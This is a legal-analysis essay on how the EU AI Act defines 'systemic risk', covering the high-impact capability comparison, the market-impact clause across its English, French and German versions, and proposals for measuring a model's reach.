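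Even with this adjustment, the level reading leaves some measurement questions open, including whether to compare total risk or only the risk that each model adds. Suppose a more common harm, such as a large fraud scheme, has a 40% yearly chance of occurring without AI, 41% with the older model and 43% with the frontier model. The total risk is only about 5% higher with the frontier model than with the older one, but the frontier model adds three times as much risk. Added risk seems the better measure, because Article 3(65) is about risk that comes from a model's capabilities, and the 40% baseline exists without them.

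The test also doesn't specify which "less advanced" model to use for comparison, and more risks will pass if that model is from 2022 than if it is from last year. Nor does it give a figure for a "significant" difference. A provider and the Commission could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether one of its risks is systemic.

### A standard that moves

Article 3(64) compares models with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises over time. In paragraph 38 of its guidelines, the European Commission expects the required level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve" and expressly rejects a fixed level. When a provider disputes that its model qualifies, the Commission asks whether the model was among the most advanced at the time of notification.

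Carey calls the definition "recursive" because, he says, it defines high-impact capabilities as those higher than current ones. This slightly overstates the problem, since a model only has to match the best existing models. He argues more convincingly that a standard based on past models gives companies little guidance about future ones. A company planning to release a model in a year has to guess how good its competitors' models will be by then.

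Article 3(63) excludes models that have not yet been released, so a much stronger model that a company has only tested in its own laboratory probably does not raise the standard for high-impact capabilities that applies to everyone else.

"Most advanced" is also plural, and the Act does not specify whether it covers the top three models or the top thirty. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) shows how an authority might set the cutoff. It was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, but does not state the Commission's position.

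Their method starts with existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. It combines the results into one measure, using weights from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that compresses many scores into a few underlying factors. They cite earlier research in which three such factors explained 97% of the variation in models' capabilities. A model has high-impact capabilities if it reaches a threshold based on a chosen reference model. Their worked example uses four tests, more than 30 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. A model that does poorly on individual tests can be ruled out without taking them all.

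Which models qualify depends mostly on the choice of reference model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority as a matter of law, policy and risk. If the authority kept GPT-4o, released in 2024, as the reference, a great many models would qualify by now and the standard would in effect be fixed. They recommend updating the tests and thresholds every six months instead.

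A combined score could also miss a model that is mediocre overall but as good as any at one dangerous skill, such as virology. Comparing models skill by skill would avoid the level reading's worst result, but it requires a separate test for each danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that coding tests would be useless for assessing biological capabilities.

The hospital example illustrates what Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem", in which an older model drops out of the definition although its risks have not changed. Suppose the frontier model comes out in 2025 and raises the yearly chance of an attack to 3%. By 2028 the best models raise it to 8%. The 2025 model still raises it to 3%, but it is no longer among the most advanced, so its provider can argue that the duties in Article 55 no longer apply.

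The same can happen with new models. A mid-range model released in 2028 might raise the chance to 5%. It would be more dangerous than any model on the market in 2025 but could still fall short of the standard from the start. The Commission could fill some of these gaps by designating models, but only one at a time.

In practice, an ageing model will probably not lose its systemic-risk status automatically. If its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, its age does not change that, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities continues unless the provider rebuts it or the Commission raises the threshold. The guidelines explain how to contest classification when notifying a model and how to seek reassessment after a designation, but not what happens to a model that qualified through its capabilities and then fell behind the most advanced models. They also call for providers to assess and mitigate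 systemic risks throughout a model's "entire lifecycle", which is hard to reconcile with an automatic loss of status.

Still, there are good reasons for a moving standard. A level fixed in 2024 would by now cover a large share of the market, including models from fairly small companies, and would do little to identify the newest dangers. People also get better at defending themselves against familiar threats. Hospitals, for example, can patch the flaws that last year's models were good at finding. Recital 111 accordingly calls for adjusting the compute threshold over time to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

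These are reasons for choosing whom to regulate, but they do not show that older models have stopped posing systemic risks. To separate the two questions, Hacker and colleagues would limit the duties through explicit thresholds, such as training compute, test scores, release date or company size. The rules could then stop covering an old model without implying that it had become safe. They also point out that the present standard becomes especially unclear when progress stalls, because nearly all models count as "most advanced" once the rest catch up with the leaders.

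### Is the definition circular?

Lee and Chaudhry (2024), in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a guide for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, write that the Act's definition of systemic risk "appears circular" at first glance. Article 51 classifies a model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities.

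The definition of systemic risk is not viciously circular, because people can apply it without already knowing what the term means. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and does not mention systemic risk. An authority can therefore test a model, compare the results with those of the best models, and then ask which risks come from the capabilities it has found.

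A school could similarly call pupils "high-reach" if they are as tall as its tallest pupils, and define "shelf risk" as the risk specific to high-reach pupils. These rules would be silly, but a teacher could apply them with a tape measure.

Article 3(64) contains a smaller loop. Someone has to rank models by capability to find the most advanced ones, and the capabilities of those models then set the standard. The loop breaks if someone decides on outside grounds where the top group ends, for example by choosing a reference model. Until then, the definition is vague, which is a different fault from being circular.

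The circularity would be a problem if a court read "high-impact" in its everyday sense, as covering capabilities that can do great harm. The court would then have to identify the risks before it could identify the capabilities, and vice versa. Article 3(64) avoids this by defining "high-impact" without reference to impact, so the test is workable, although the label is poorly chosen.

The more serious problem is that no step in this chain measures danger. Recital 111 treats a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, any model that meets the threshold for such capabilities is presumed to have systemic risk. Even if every model were harmless, the most capable few would still start out classified as models "with systemic risk". Any information about actual danger has to come from the rest of Article 3(65).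 Lee and Chaudhry also find it there, taking the list of negative effects as a hint of what worried the legislators.

### "High-impact" beside "significant impact"

Under the definition, a risk specific to "high-impact" capabilities must also have a "significant impact" on the Union market. According to the summary in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow at the Chair, finds these two terms unclear and repetitive in his 2025 paper. He thinks they invite confusion about where a risk comes from and how far it affects the market, and that they leave systemic risk open to two interpretations.

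"High-impact" describes how a model compares with other models, while "significant impact" describes what a risk does to the market. A reader could easily confuse the two and assume that a high-impact capability has a significant impact by definition, so that the market condition is met automatically. But a model can be the best in the world at proving theorems without noticeably affecting the market, and a mediocre model can affect the market a great deal if millions of people use it.

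The difference is easier to see in the French and German versions. French uses *capacités à fort impact* for the capabilities but *incidence significative* for the effect on the market. German uses *hohe Wirkkraft* for the first and *erhebliche Auswirkungen* for the second. Neither version repeats the same word, as the English does with "impact", so it would be unwise to build a legal argument on that repetition.

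Karathanasis also worries that providers will exploit the ambiguity by conceding that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic. Under the level reading, they could do this simply by showing that some less advanced model poses about as much risk. A provider can choose whichever comparison helps its case, and it knows far more about its own models than the Commission does. This worry is better founded than the one about repetition.

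### One model or the whole class?

Article 3(65) refers to "the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", in the plural. This could mean the capabilities of the model under assessment, or those of the most advanced models as a group.

Suppose frontier models typically raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1% to 3%. One provider removes most of the biology from its training data, and its model raises the chance only to 1.1%, though it is as good as any at everything else. If the definition applies to each model separately, an engineered epidemic is not a systemic risk of this model, and the provider can leave it out of its assessment. If the definition applies to frontier models as a class, an engineered epidemic is a systemic risk for every provider of these models, so this provider still has to assess it and will presumably find that its own model adds very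 little.

The definition refers to "general-purpose AI models" in the plural, which favours reading it as being about the class. Article 51 uses the singular where it refers to a particular model. The French and German texts of the definition also use the plural.

Article 52(2) is compatible with a class-level reading of the definition, even though it lets a provider argue that its model, "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. The class can determine which risks are systemic, and the individual model can determine whether, and how strongly, those risks are present.

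This combination also makes practical sense. A provider usually cannot know that its model is bad at biology without testing it. If each model's own capabilities determined which risks were systemic, the provider would have to do much of the assessment to find out whether it was required.

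## Must a systemic risk have a significant impact on the Union market?

A risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities must also satisfy the middle part of Article 3(65), which concerns the risk's effects. In that part, the phrase "having a significant impact on the Union market" comes before two phrases that start with "due to". The first is about the models' reach, and the second is about negative effects on five interests, such as public health and fundamental rights. It is not obvious what the "or" between these two phrases joins.

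On the causal reading, every systemic risk has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can be caused by reach or by negative effects. On the alternative reading, "or" separates two independent ways to meet this element. A risk can have a significant market impact due to reach, or it can have negative effects on a listed interest, even without a market impact.

Brackets make the difference easier to see:

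```
CAUSAL READING
a risk having a significant impact on the Union market
    [ due to reach   OR   due to negative effects ]

ALTERNATIVE READING
a risk
    [ having a significant impact on the Union market due to reach ]
    OR
    [ due to negative effects ]
```

Most large risks satisfy this part of the definition on either reading. If a flaw in a popular model stops thousands of companies from paying their suppliers, the flaw harms the market because of the model's reach. If a model helps criminals shut down a region's hospitals, the shutdown harms employers, insurers and suppliers as well as patients.

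The readings lead to different conclusions when a harm does not affect commerce. Suppose a model can identify anonymous writers from their style, so thousands of people stop criticising their governments online. That would seriously harm freedom of expression, but any effect on the market would be hard to find.

### The English sentence

The causal reading is more natural in English. In "the train was late due to snow, or due to a strike", both phrases explain why the train was late. The alternative reading has to attach the second "due to" to "risk", which reverses cause and effect by making the risk a result of its own negative effects.

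The alternative reading would also let a risk qualify through fairly minor negative effects, as long as they could spread, because "significant" describes only the market impact. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted a demanding test for economic harm but almost none for harm to people.

The best evidence for the alternative reading in the English text is the comma after "reach", which seems to separate the words about the market from what follows. But the comma was already in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December 2023, where the next words were "and with". Whoever changed those words probably just left the comma in place.

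Academic writers have not settled on one reading. Hacker and colleagues state that a provider or regulator must show a separate market impact, which is the causal reading. But elsewhere in the same paper, they break the definition into three elements and leave out the market. Carey's paraphrase also fits the causal reading, since it describes risks with consequences across the internal market that arise from a model's broad influence or potential for harm.

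Karathanasis's classification of risks fits the alternative reading better. According to the summary by Chair AI Regulation, it has separate headings for market impact, societal impact and "dual impacts", where a risk has both. The "dual impacts" heading suggests that some systemic risks have only a societal impact.

### The German and French sentences

The German and French versions are much clearer than the English. The wording below comes from the Council of the EU's German and French texts of the Act as adopted.

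| Language | Market impact | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| English | "having a significant impact on the Union market" | "due to their reach, or due to" |
| German | *erhebliche Auswirkungen auf den Unionsmarkt hat* ("has significant effects on the Union market") | *aufgrund deren Reichweite oder aufgrund* ("because of their reach or because of") |
| French | *ayant une incidence significative sur le marché de l'Union* ("having a significant impact on the Union market") | *en raison de leur portée ou d'effets* ("because of their reach or of effects") |

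The German version puts the causes before the impact. Translated in that order, it describes a risk that, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on certain interests, has significant effects on the Union market. Both causes belong to a clause whose verb is *hat* ("has"), and the object of that verb is the effect on the market. The negative effects therefore cannot be read as a separate way for a risk to qualify as systemic.

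The French version keeps the English order but uses *en raison* ("because") only once and has no comma after *portée* ("reach"). The words *ou d'effets* ("or of effects") depend on that *en raison*, so the negative effects have to be a cause of the market impact. In theory, *d'effets* could attach to *risque* instead, giving "a risk of negative effects", but *risque* is more than twenty words earlier and nobody would read the sentence that way.

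The French and German versions do differ on what spreads across the value chain. In French it is the risk, because *propagé* is masculine singular and so agrees with *risque*, not with the feminine *incidence* or the plural *effets*. In German, the words about spreading directly follow the market impact and have a plural verb, so they most naturally describe the *Auswirkungen*, the effects on the market. The German wording therefore implies that there are always market effects to spread, which also supports the causal reading.

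### How the Court would compare them

In *CILFIT*, the Court of Justice held that interpreting EU law requires comparing its language versions. In *Cricket St Thomas* (1990), it added that one version cannot serve as the sole basis for an interpretation or override the others.

In *Bouchereau*, the language versions of a directive conflicted. A London court was considering whether to recommend deporting a French worker after a drugs conviction. The English text used the word "measures" in two articles, while nearly all the other versions used different words in the two articles. The Court of Justice refused to draw any conclusion from the terminology and looked to the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

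The Court may not need *Bouchereau*'s rule on diverging language versions to interpret the words about the Union market in Article 3(65). The English text allows two readings, but the German allows only the causal one, and the French practically allows only that one too. The causal reading therefore fits all three versions, and the ambiguity of the English does not put it in conflict with the others.

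Anyone arguing for the alternative reading would have to show that the English text differs in meaning from the German and French, and then that the Act's purpose supports their reading. The Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights would help with the second step, and the Court often considers purpose even when the wording looks clear. A court would also want to check some of the other 21 language versions before relying on the German and French.

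### From "and with" to "or due to"

The change from "and with" in the December 2023 draft to "or due to" in the final text also helps us choose between the readings. The table shows which kinds of risk qualify under the draft and under each reading of the final text.

| Kind of risk | December 2023 draft | Causal reading | Alternative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market impact due to reach, plus harm to a listed interest | passes | passes | passes |
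| Market impact due to reach, without harm to a listed interest | fails | passes | passes |
| Market impact due to harm to a listed interest, without wide reach | fails | passes | passes |
| Harm to a listed interest, without a market impact | fails | fails | passes |

Both readings make the definition wider than it was in the draft, which is awkward if the revisers were only supposed to tidy the language. The causal reading changes less, because it still requires every systemic risk to have a significant impact on the market. Under the alternative reading, no single element in the middle of the definition is required of every systemic risk.

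The choice of words also makes the negative effects a second cause of the market impact, because the drafter repeated the "due to" that already introduced reach. A drafter who wanted two independent routes could have expressed that quite clearly by replacing "and" with "or" and keeping "with", giving a risk with a market impact "or with" negative effects.

The phrase's drafting history is also an argument for the alternative reading, but it explains the December draft better than the final text. "Significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" began as a single test for classifying models, and it is still a single test in Recital 111. On the alternative reading, the words about market and reach therefore belong together, and the negative effects were always separate. However, Recital 111 concerns which models to classify, and it keeps a test that the negotiators removed from the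 classification rule itself.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Appendix 1.2.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* follows the causal reading. It lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk:

1. the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities;
2. it has a "significant impact on the Union market";
3. that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

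The Code therefore always requires market impact. Appendix 1.2.2 moves reach to a separate list of "contributing characteristics", which count towards a finding that a risk is systemic but are not required for it. Negative effects on the five interests appear earlier, in Appendix 1.1, as the types of risk from which a provider draws up its initial list. The Code also follows the German version on spreading, since it requires "said impact" to be able to spread.

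The Code is weaker evidence than the German text. Independent experts led the drafting, and it binds no court. Under its recitals, Appendix 1 is to be interpreted in light of Article 3(65) when in doubt, so the Code is little help to a provider that is unsure what Article 3(65) means. Still, the Code shows how people who spent months on the definition understood it, and the Commission assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025.

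The causal reading is very likely right, and the chance that a court would adopt it seems to be about 90%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the law's purpose rather than its wording. How much this reading narrows the definition depends on what counts as an impact on the Union market.

### A market of goods or a market of rights?

On the narrow reading, an impact on the Union market is an economic one, such as lost output, disrupted supply or distorted competition. This is what most people would take "market" to mean. Article 3(65) also supports this reading because it lists fundamental rights and "society as a whole" separately. The drafters would hardly have needed to describe effects on them as causes of a market impact if "market" already included them.

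The Act's legal basis can also support the narrow reading. The European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024), the German version of the Act, opens by citing Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 covers data protection. Article 114, on which most of the Act depends, lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market can work. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because Article 114's predecessor did not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. A cautious drafter might therefore want a visible link between systemic risk and commerce.

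But Article 114 limits what a law as a whole may do, and does not require every danger the law covers to be economic. EU toy safety rules rest on the same power, and nobody has to prove that a choking hazard disrupts trade. The rules help the market by letting manufacturers follow one standard in every member state, and they also protect children. Article 114(3) calls for a high level of protection in proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers.

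The DSA is an even closer comparison. It has the same legal basis but no market condition, so the treaty did not require the legislators to write one into Article 3(65). Nor does the treaty require a narrow reading of the condition.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the broad reading. They argue that the Union market is a space built by law, citing scholarship that goes back to Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who argued that markets depend on social and political institutions. Fundamental rights are among the rules that make up this market, so a serious attack on those rights is also an impact on the market. They add that the Act's aims include protecting fundamental rights and that its list of high-risk uses goes far beyond buying and selling.

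Other parts of the Act give this view some support. The French text of Recital 3 in the Official Journal describes the Act as ensuring uniform protection of public interests and citizens' rights throughout the internal market, on the basis of Article 114. Under Article 3(10), a company can make a model available on the Union market free of charge, if it does so in the course of a commercial activity. The 2026 amendments also use "Union market" in the ordinary sense of product law, as the place where companies supply products. In product law, a dangerous product is a market problem because it can hurt someone, whether or not it causes financial loss.

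The broad reading has a serious weakness because, if harm to rights is automatically harm to the market, Article 3(65) describes an impact that is due to itself. The market condition would then add very little, and the causal reading would amount to the alternative reading, which the German text rules out.

A more moderate version avoids most of this problem. Harm to rights would count when it damages the conditions that people and companies need to take part in the market, such as equal access to jobs, functioning courts or trust in public information. This keeps the harm distinct from the market impact, without requiring either to be measured in money. If a model screens women out of thousands of jobs, the discrimination is the harm to rights and their exclusion from the labour market is the market impact.

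### An election that costs nobody money

Suppose a group uses a frontier model to hold personal conversations with three million voters before a national election. The model tells some of them the wrong polling date and persuades others that voting is pointless. As a result, 200,000 people stay at home, and a party that would otherwise have lost wins. The new government keeps its predecessor's economic policy, and no company loses money.

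On the alternative reading, the risk of such an attack meets this part of the definition, because harm to society or to fundamental rights is enough. On the causal reading with a narrow view of the market, it does not, so a provider would have no duty under Article 55 to assess whether its model could be used to steal an election in this way.

It would be absurd if a stolen election counted as a systemic risk only when it affected the economy, because the same fraud could then qualify if the false winner raised corporation tax but not if he left it unchanged. In practice, a provider would struggle to show that a stolen election had no economic effects, since governments set taxes and spend a large share of national income.

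The moderate version of the broad reading handles the case better. Elected governments make and enforce the market's rules, both in their own countries and through their votes in the Council. If people cannot trust elections, they have less reason to trust the resulting laws. That is a real effect on the institutions the market depends on, even though it won't be recorded as a financial loss.

The legislators also seem to have wanted the definition to cover elections. The recital on systemic risk in the December draft, an early version of Recital 110, already mentioned negative effects on "democratic processes, public and economic security". It would be strange to list economic security separately from democratic processes if every systemic risk had to do economic damage.

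The Code is the clearest evidence on this point. Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic, and one of them is harmful manipulation, which the Code says could undermine democratic processes. Signatories must treat it as systemic even without proof of economic loss, so they cannot use the narrow reading to exclude it. Since the Code also makes market impact essential, its drafters apparently thought that manipulating large populations could meet that condition without a loss to any business.

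The General Court's November 2025 judgment in *Amazon v Commission* supports the same conclusion, although it concerns the DSA. Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?* reports that Amazon borrowed the meaning from financial regulation and argued that online marketplaces cannot pose systemic risks because they do not form an interconnected system. The court rejected this argument and held that risks are systemic if they "could affect a significant part of the population", and that their scale and impact set them apart from other risks. It did not look for economic damage. The judgment can't settle the AI Act's definition, which contains wording about the market that the DSA lacks, but it makes a purely economic interpretation of systemic risk harder to defend.

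The moderate version of the broad reading is probably correct. The evidence favours it by perhaps 70 to 30, which is much less one-sided than the evidence for the causal reading, because the ordinary meaning of "market" supports the narrow view. If the broad reading is right, the causal and alternative readings will usually lead to the same result for large-scale harms. The market condition would then mostly screen out harms too small or isolated to matter to the Union as a whole.

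### How large is "significant"?

The AI Act gives no figure for a significant impact, but the Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets figures for the same phrase when applying it to companies. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* notes that these thresholds are alternatives. The DMA presumes a significant impact if a company provides its service in at least three member states and has either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a value of at least €75 billion in the last year.

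TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged that presumption, among others, before the General Court (2024). It argued that its worldwide value came mainly from China and that its European turnover was low, so its impact on the EU's internal market could not be significant. Euronews (2024) reported that the court rejected these arguments. The court accepted that ByteDance's value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected its potential to make money from them. ByteDance appealed, according to eucrim's *Case T-1077/23*.

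Copying the DMA's thresholds into the AI Act would be a mistake, because they measure the size of a company rather than the size of a harm. A model's risks can be serious or modest whatever the size of the company that releases it. ByteDance's case does show that current European revenue does not settle whether an impact is significant.

The size of an economic loss is also a poor guide unless it is compared with something. A cyberattack that shuts down one region's hospitals and does €10 billion of damage equals less than 0.1% of the EU's annual output of roughly €18 trillion. The same damage is very large compared with the region's own economy or its hospital spending. Article 3(65) does not specify which comparison to make. It would be odd if a disaster on that scale failed the test only because the EU's economy is large, so "significant" can hardly mean a large percentage of that economy.

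For harms without a price, the share of the population affected is a sensible starting point, and *Amazon* provides some legal authority for using it. Severity has to count as well, because the share affected doesn't distinguish deaths from irritating emails. The Act's definition of risk already includes severity.

It makes more sense to judge significance by the loss an event would cause if it occurred than by the expected loss. If the hospital attack would cause a €10 billion loss and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is €100 million a year. Using expected loss could exclude an unlikely catastrophe from the definition before anyone had assessed it, although rare and extreme events are a large part of what Article 55 is for. The low probability can still affect how much effort the provider puts into reducing the risk.

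### Does the impact have to exist already?

The impact on the Union market does not need to have happened already, although the words "having a significant impact" and the present-tense *hat* in the German version could suggest that it does. Article 3(65) includes impact due to "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, and an effect that has not happened yet will normally have its impact later. Sometimes the impact comes first, as when fear of an attack raises insurance premiums, but the definition can't be limited to such cases.

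Article 55 also suggests that the impact need not have happened yet. It requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks, including those that may stem from a model's development. Under the Code, signatories complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market, when few people outside the company can have used it. If only existing market impacts counted, that assessment would almost never find a systemic risk. If a provider found that its model could help build a biological weapon, the risk would not count as systemic until an attack had happened.

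The impact can therefore be prospective, which is about as certain as anything in the definition. The one open question is whether reach can also be prospective, because the words "reasonably foreseeable" apply only to negative effects. A provider could argue that reach has to be actual, so a model that nobody uses yet has none.

### Does the impact have to cross a border?

A provider might argue that the "Union" market means more than one country's market. On that reading, the stolen election would fall outside the definition if its voters and consequences were all in one member state.

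Article 3(65) does not expressly require a systemic risk to affect a minimum number of member states. Article 3(61) does set a minimum for a "widespread infringement", which must either harm people in at least two member states besides the one where it began or the company is based, or be committed by the same operator in at least three. The contrast suggests that the legislators did not want a minimum for systemic risk.

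In *Amazon*, the company argued that risks to democracy are national, and that it was unfair to regulate only platforms large enough to operate across several countries. According to Palumbo, the court replied that the number of users matters even if a platform operates in only one member state, and that the EU has its own democratic process. Palumbo concludes that a risk can arise at EU level even if only people in one country are exposed to it.

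A border test would also produce poor results. A fraud that hits 2,000 people in each of three countries would pass, while the collapse of Germany's benefits system might not, even though Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population. The internal market is by definition an area without internal frontiers, so serious damage to a large part of it is damage to the Union market, even if it all occurs in one country. The size of that country still matters. The same failure in Malta would affect about 0.1% of the EU's population, and anyone calling it systemic would have to show unusually severe harm or effects that spread beyond Malta.

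## When does a model's reach make a risk systemic?

On the causal reading of Article 3(65), a model's reach is one of two factors that can give a risk its significant impact on the Union market. Recital 111 and Annex XIII come closest to explaining reach, but both concern which models count as having systemic risk, a slightly different question from when reach makes a risk systemic.

### Recital 111 and the deleted test

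Under Recital 111, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Reach alone therefore seems to be enough, so a chatbot with mediocre capabilities and 100 million users would qualify.

The same sentence begins by attributing systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with its ending. Article 51 fits the beginning better. The negotiators deleted its reach test in December 2023, and a recital cannot restore a deleted rule.

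Reach can still matter when the Commission designates a model. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a), even though point (a) covers only capabilities. In the Council of the European Union's November 2023 draft, the comparison also covered the reach test, so "impact" had something to refer to. The word remained in the text after the reach test was removed.

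In its general FAQ, the European Commission fills the gap by comparing a model's impact with that of the most advanced models. This is probably the best reading available, but it makes the standard depend on how popular the leading models are.

### What Annex XIII counts

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for these designations. Five concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and benchmark results, and two concern its users. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, point (f) is whether the model "has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". The Commission must presume that it does once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Point (g) is just "the number of registered end-users".

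The Annex does not contain the threshold of one million end users that some commentary on the Act gives, and the European Union's 2026 amendments did not add one. The Commission could add one under Article 52(4), which lets it update the criteria through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

The presumption at 10,000 business users settles only one of seven criteria, which are meant to be weighed together in "an overall assessment" (Recital 111). The provider doesn't have to tell the Commission when its model reaches that number. If the model passes 10^25 FLOP, however, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the model has systemic-risk status unless the Commission accepts the provider's objections. A model could therefore have 50,000 business users for years without getting that status.

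The threshold of 10,000 registered business users is low. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so a model reaches the threshold once about one in 3,000 of them has registered to use it.

The DMA uses the same figure of 10,000 business users, but its Article 3(2)(b), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 3 - 4) — Gatekeepers*, counts only those that are "yearly active". The Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* also lists 45 million monthly end users among the conditions for a gatekeeper. Annex XIII counts registrations, so a bakery that opened an account in 2024, tried the model twice and never used it again still counts towards the 10,000.

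Counting registrations works badly for models with open weights, because a company can download one and run it on its own servers without registering with anybody. A very popular open model could therefore have few registered users. The Annex also leaves open whether users must register with the model's provider or whether an account with a product built on the model is enough. The Commission can still show that a model has a high impact, but it would have to use other evidence instead of the presumption.

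### How the Joint Research Centre's experts would measure reach

The most detailed proposal is in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of six reports that a pool of outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre. The report does not state the Commission's position.

They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send requests to the model, but not people who read an AI-written article or have an AI spam filter. They argue that if such indirect exposure counted, practically every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the measure would be useless to a regulator.

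This is a good reason to leave indirect exposure out of a general statistic, but doing so excludes some of the people with the most to lose. If a recruiter uses a model to rank 500 job applicants, only the recruiter counts as a user. The applicants never send the model a prompt, but it may treat them unfairly.

For apps and websites, Röttger and colleagues would count the registered users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a period, probably a month. Where people don't have to register, they would count IP addresses, which is less accurate because one person can use several. They don't specify the minimum number of requests but think it should be more than one, to exclude people who try a model only once.

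Use through downstream products is harder to measure. Companies usually connect their products to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. To the model's developer, a student's hobby project and a bank's app with five million customers can each look like one API user. Röttger and colleagues propose collecting figures from everyone who offers the model to users. The bank would report its app's users, the developer would report its own, and the authority would add up the figures for each model every month.

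The total would count some people twice, but the paper expects the effect to be negligible. It rejects download counts, search volumes and similar public data because these measure popularity rather than use. Surveys wouldn't work either, because people may know that they use ChatGPT but usually don't know which version of which model is answering them.

Their proposal has two thresholds. A company would have to report only if it served enough users, probably "in the thousands", a threshold they expect would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would become relevant to its systemic risk only at a much higher level, for which they suggest "millions of users". Both figures are tentative because nobody has the data to set them properly, so the proposal is to start collecting reports several months before fixing the thresholds.

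### Small biases, many users

The risks that Röttger and colleagues attribute to reach come mainly from bias. One slanted answer may do almost no harm, but millions of them could gradually change what a society believes. Their examples of model behavior include arguing against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, putting gender stereotypes into stories, treating American customs as normal everywhere, and giving misleading answers about subjects such as climate change.

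These harms come from ordinary use, and a model doesn't have to be especially capable to cause them. Röttger and colleagues think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that the milder harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now".

They cite Article 3(65) in support of using reach, but risks that ordinary models pose just as much fail its specificity requirement on the level reading. A provider could admit that its model nudges 50 million people towards one political view and still deny that this is a systemic risk. The answer would change if the most advanced models were much more persuasive than older ones. (Whether a model designated for its reach alone would have any systemic risk to assess is a further problem.)

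The claim about catastrophes seems too confident. If thousands of companies let the same model run their software, one security flaw could let an attacker hijack all of them in an afternoon, while the same flaw in an obscure model would cause only minor, local problems. The claim is easier to defend within the study's limits, because the study excludes risks that depend on where people use a model, such as in hospitals or the financial system. It also excludes the effects of AI in general, including job losses, and people who run models privately.

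Röttger and colleagues also checked whether the duties for models with systemic risk would help address bias, using the third draft of the Code of Practice, the latest at the time. Most of the duties were general enough to help, since a provider can test for bias as well as for dangerous skills, but protecting a model against theft does little about its political bias. They warn that a criterion based on reach could subject many more providers to the duties, make the rules more politically contentious and strain the regulator's resources. They don't try to settle whether the benefits would justify these drawbacks.

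They also don't settle whether the Act allows the authority to demand user figures. It may not allow this for downstream companies, because Article 91 lets the Commission request information from the provider of a general-purpose model, and a bank that puts somebody else's model in its app normally isn't such a provider. Without the bank's figures, the method would produce the undercount it was supposed to avoid.

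### Five counts for one model

Imagine a model with 2 million registered direct users and 300 business customers whose products serve another 40 million people. Everyone is in the EU. Of those 40 million, 15 million chat with the model, for example through a shop's customer service assistant. The other 25 million only receive its results, such as a credit decision.

| Method | Count |
|---|---|
| Business customers only | 300 |
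| Registered users of the provider's own app | 2,000,000 |
| App users plus API customers | 2,000,300 |
| Direct interaction, including through downstream products | 17,000,300 |
| Everyone who uses the app or whom the products serve | 42,000,000 |

The highest count is 140,000 times the lowest but still falls just short of the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users. Röttger and colleagues' method gives the fourth figure, which is well within the "millions". If the downstream companies didn't report, the method would give the third figure.

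The model could reach Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 business users, though it appears far short of it, because the 2 million people who use the app directly may include freelancers and small shops. If 9,700 of those 2 million, or about one in 200, registered as businesses, the total would be 10,000 and the presumption would apply.

Smaller choices also affect the count. If a million people use both the app and one of the shop assistants, only 16 million people interact with the model, so the fourth figure is about 6% too high. The minimum number of requests matters more, because people often contact customer service once and then not again for months. If 5 million of them send only one request in a given month, requiring more than one reduces the count to about 12 million.

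The count also depends on what a regulator treats as one model. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly recipients for ChatGPT search, according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That is roughly 35% of the EU's population, but it measures the reach of a service, which can run on several models. If those users were split equally among ten models, each model would reach about 16 million people.

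A provider could therefore lower each model's reach by releasing new versions more often, even if the public noticed no difference and every version had the same bias. For Article 3(65), it makes more sense to add up the reach of closely related versions that share the flaw in question.

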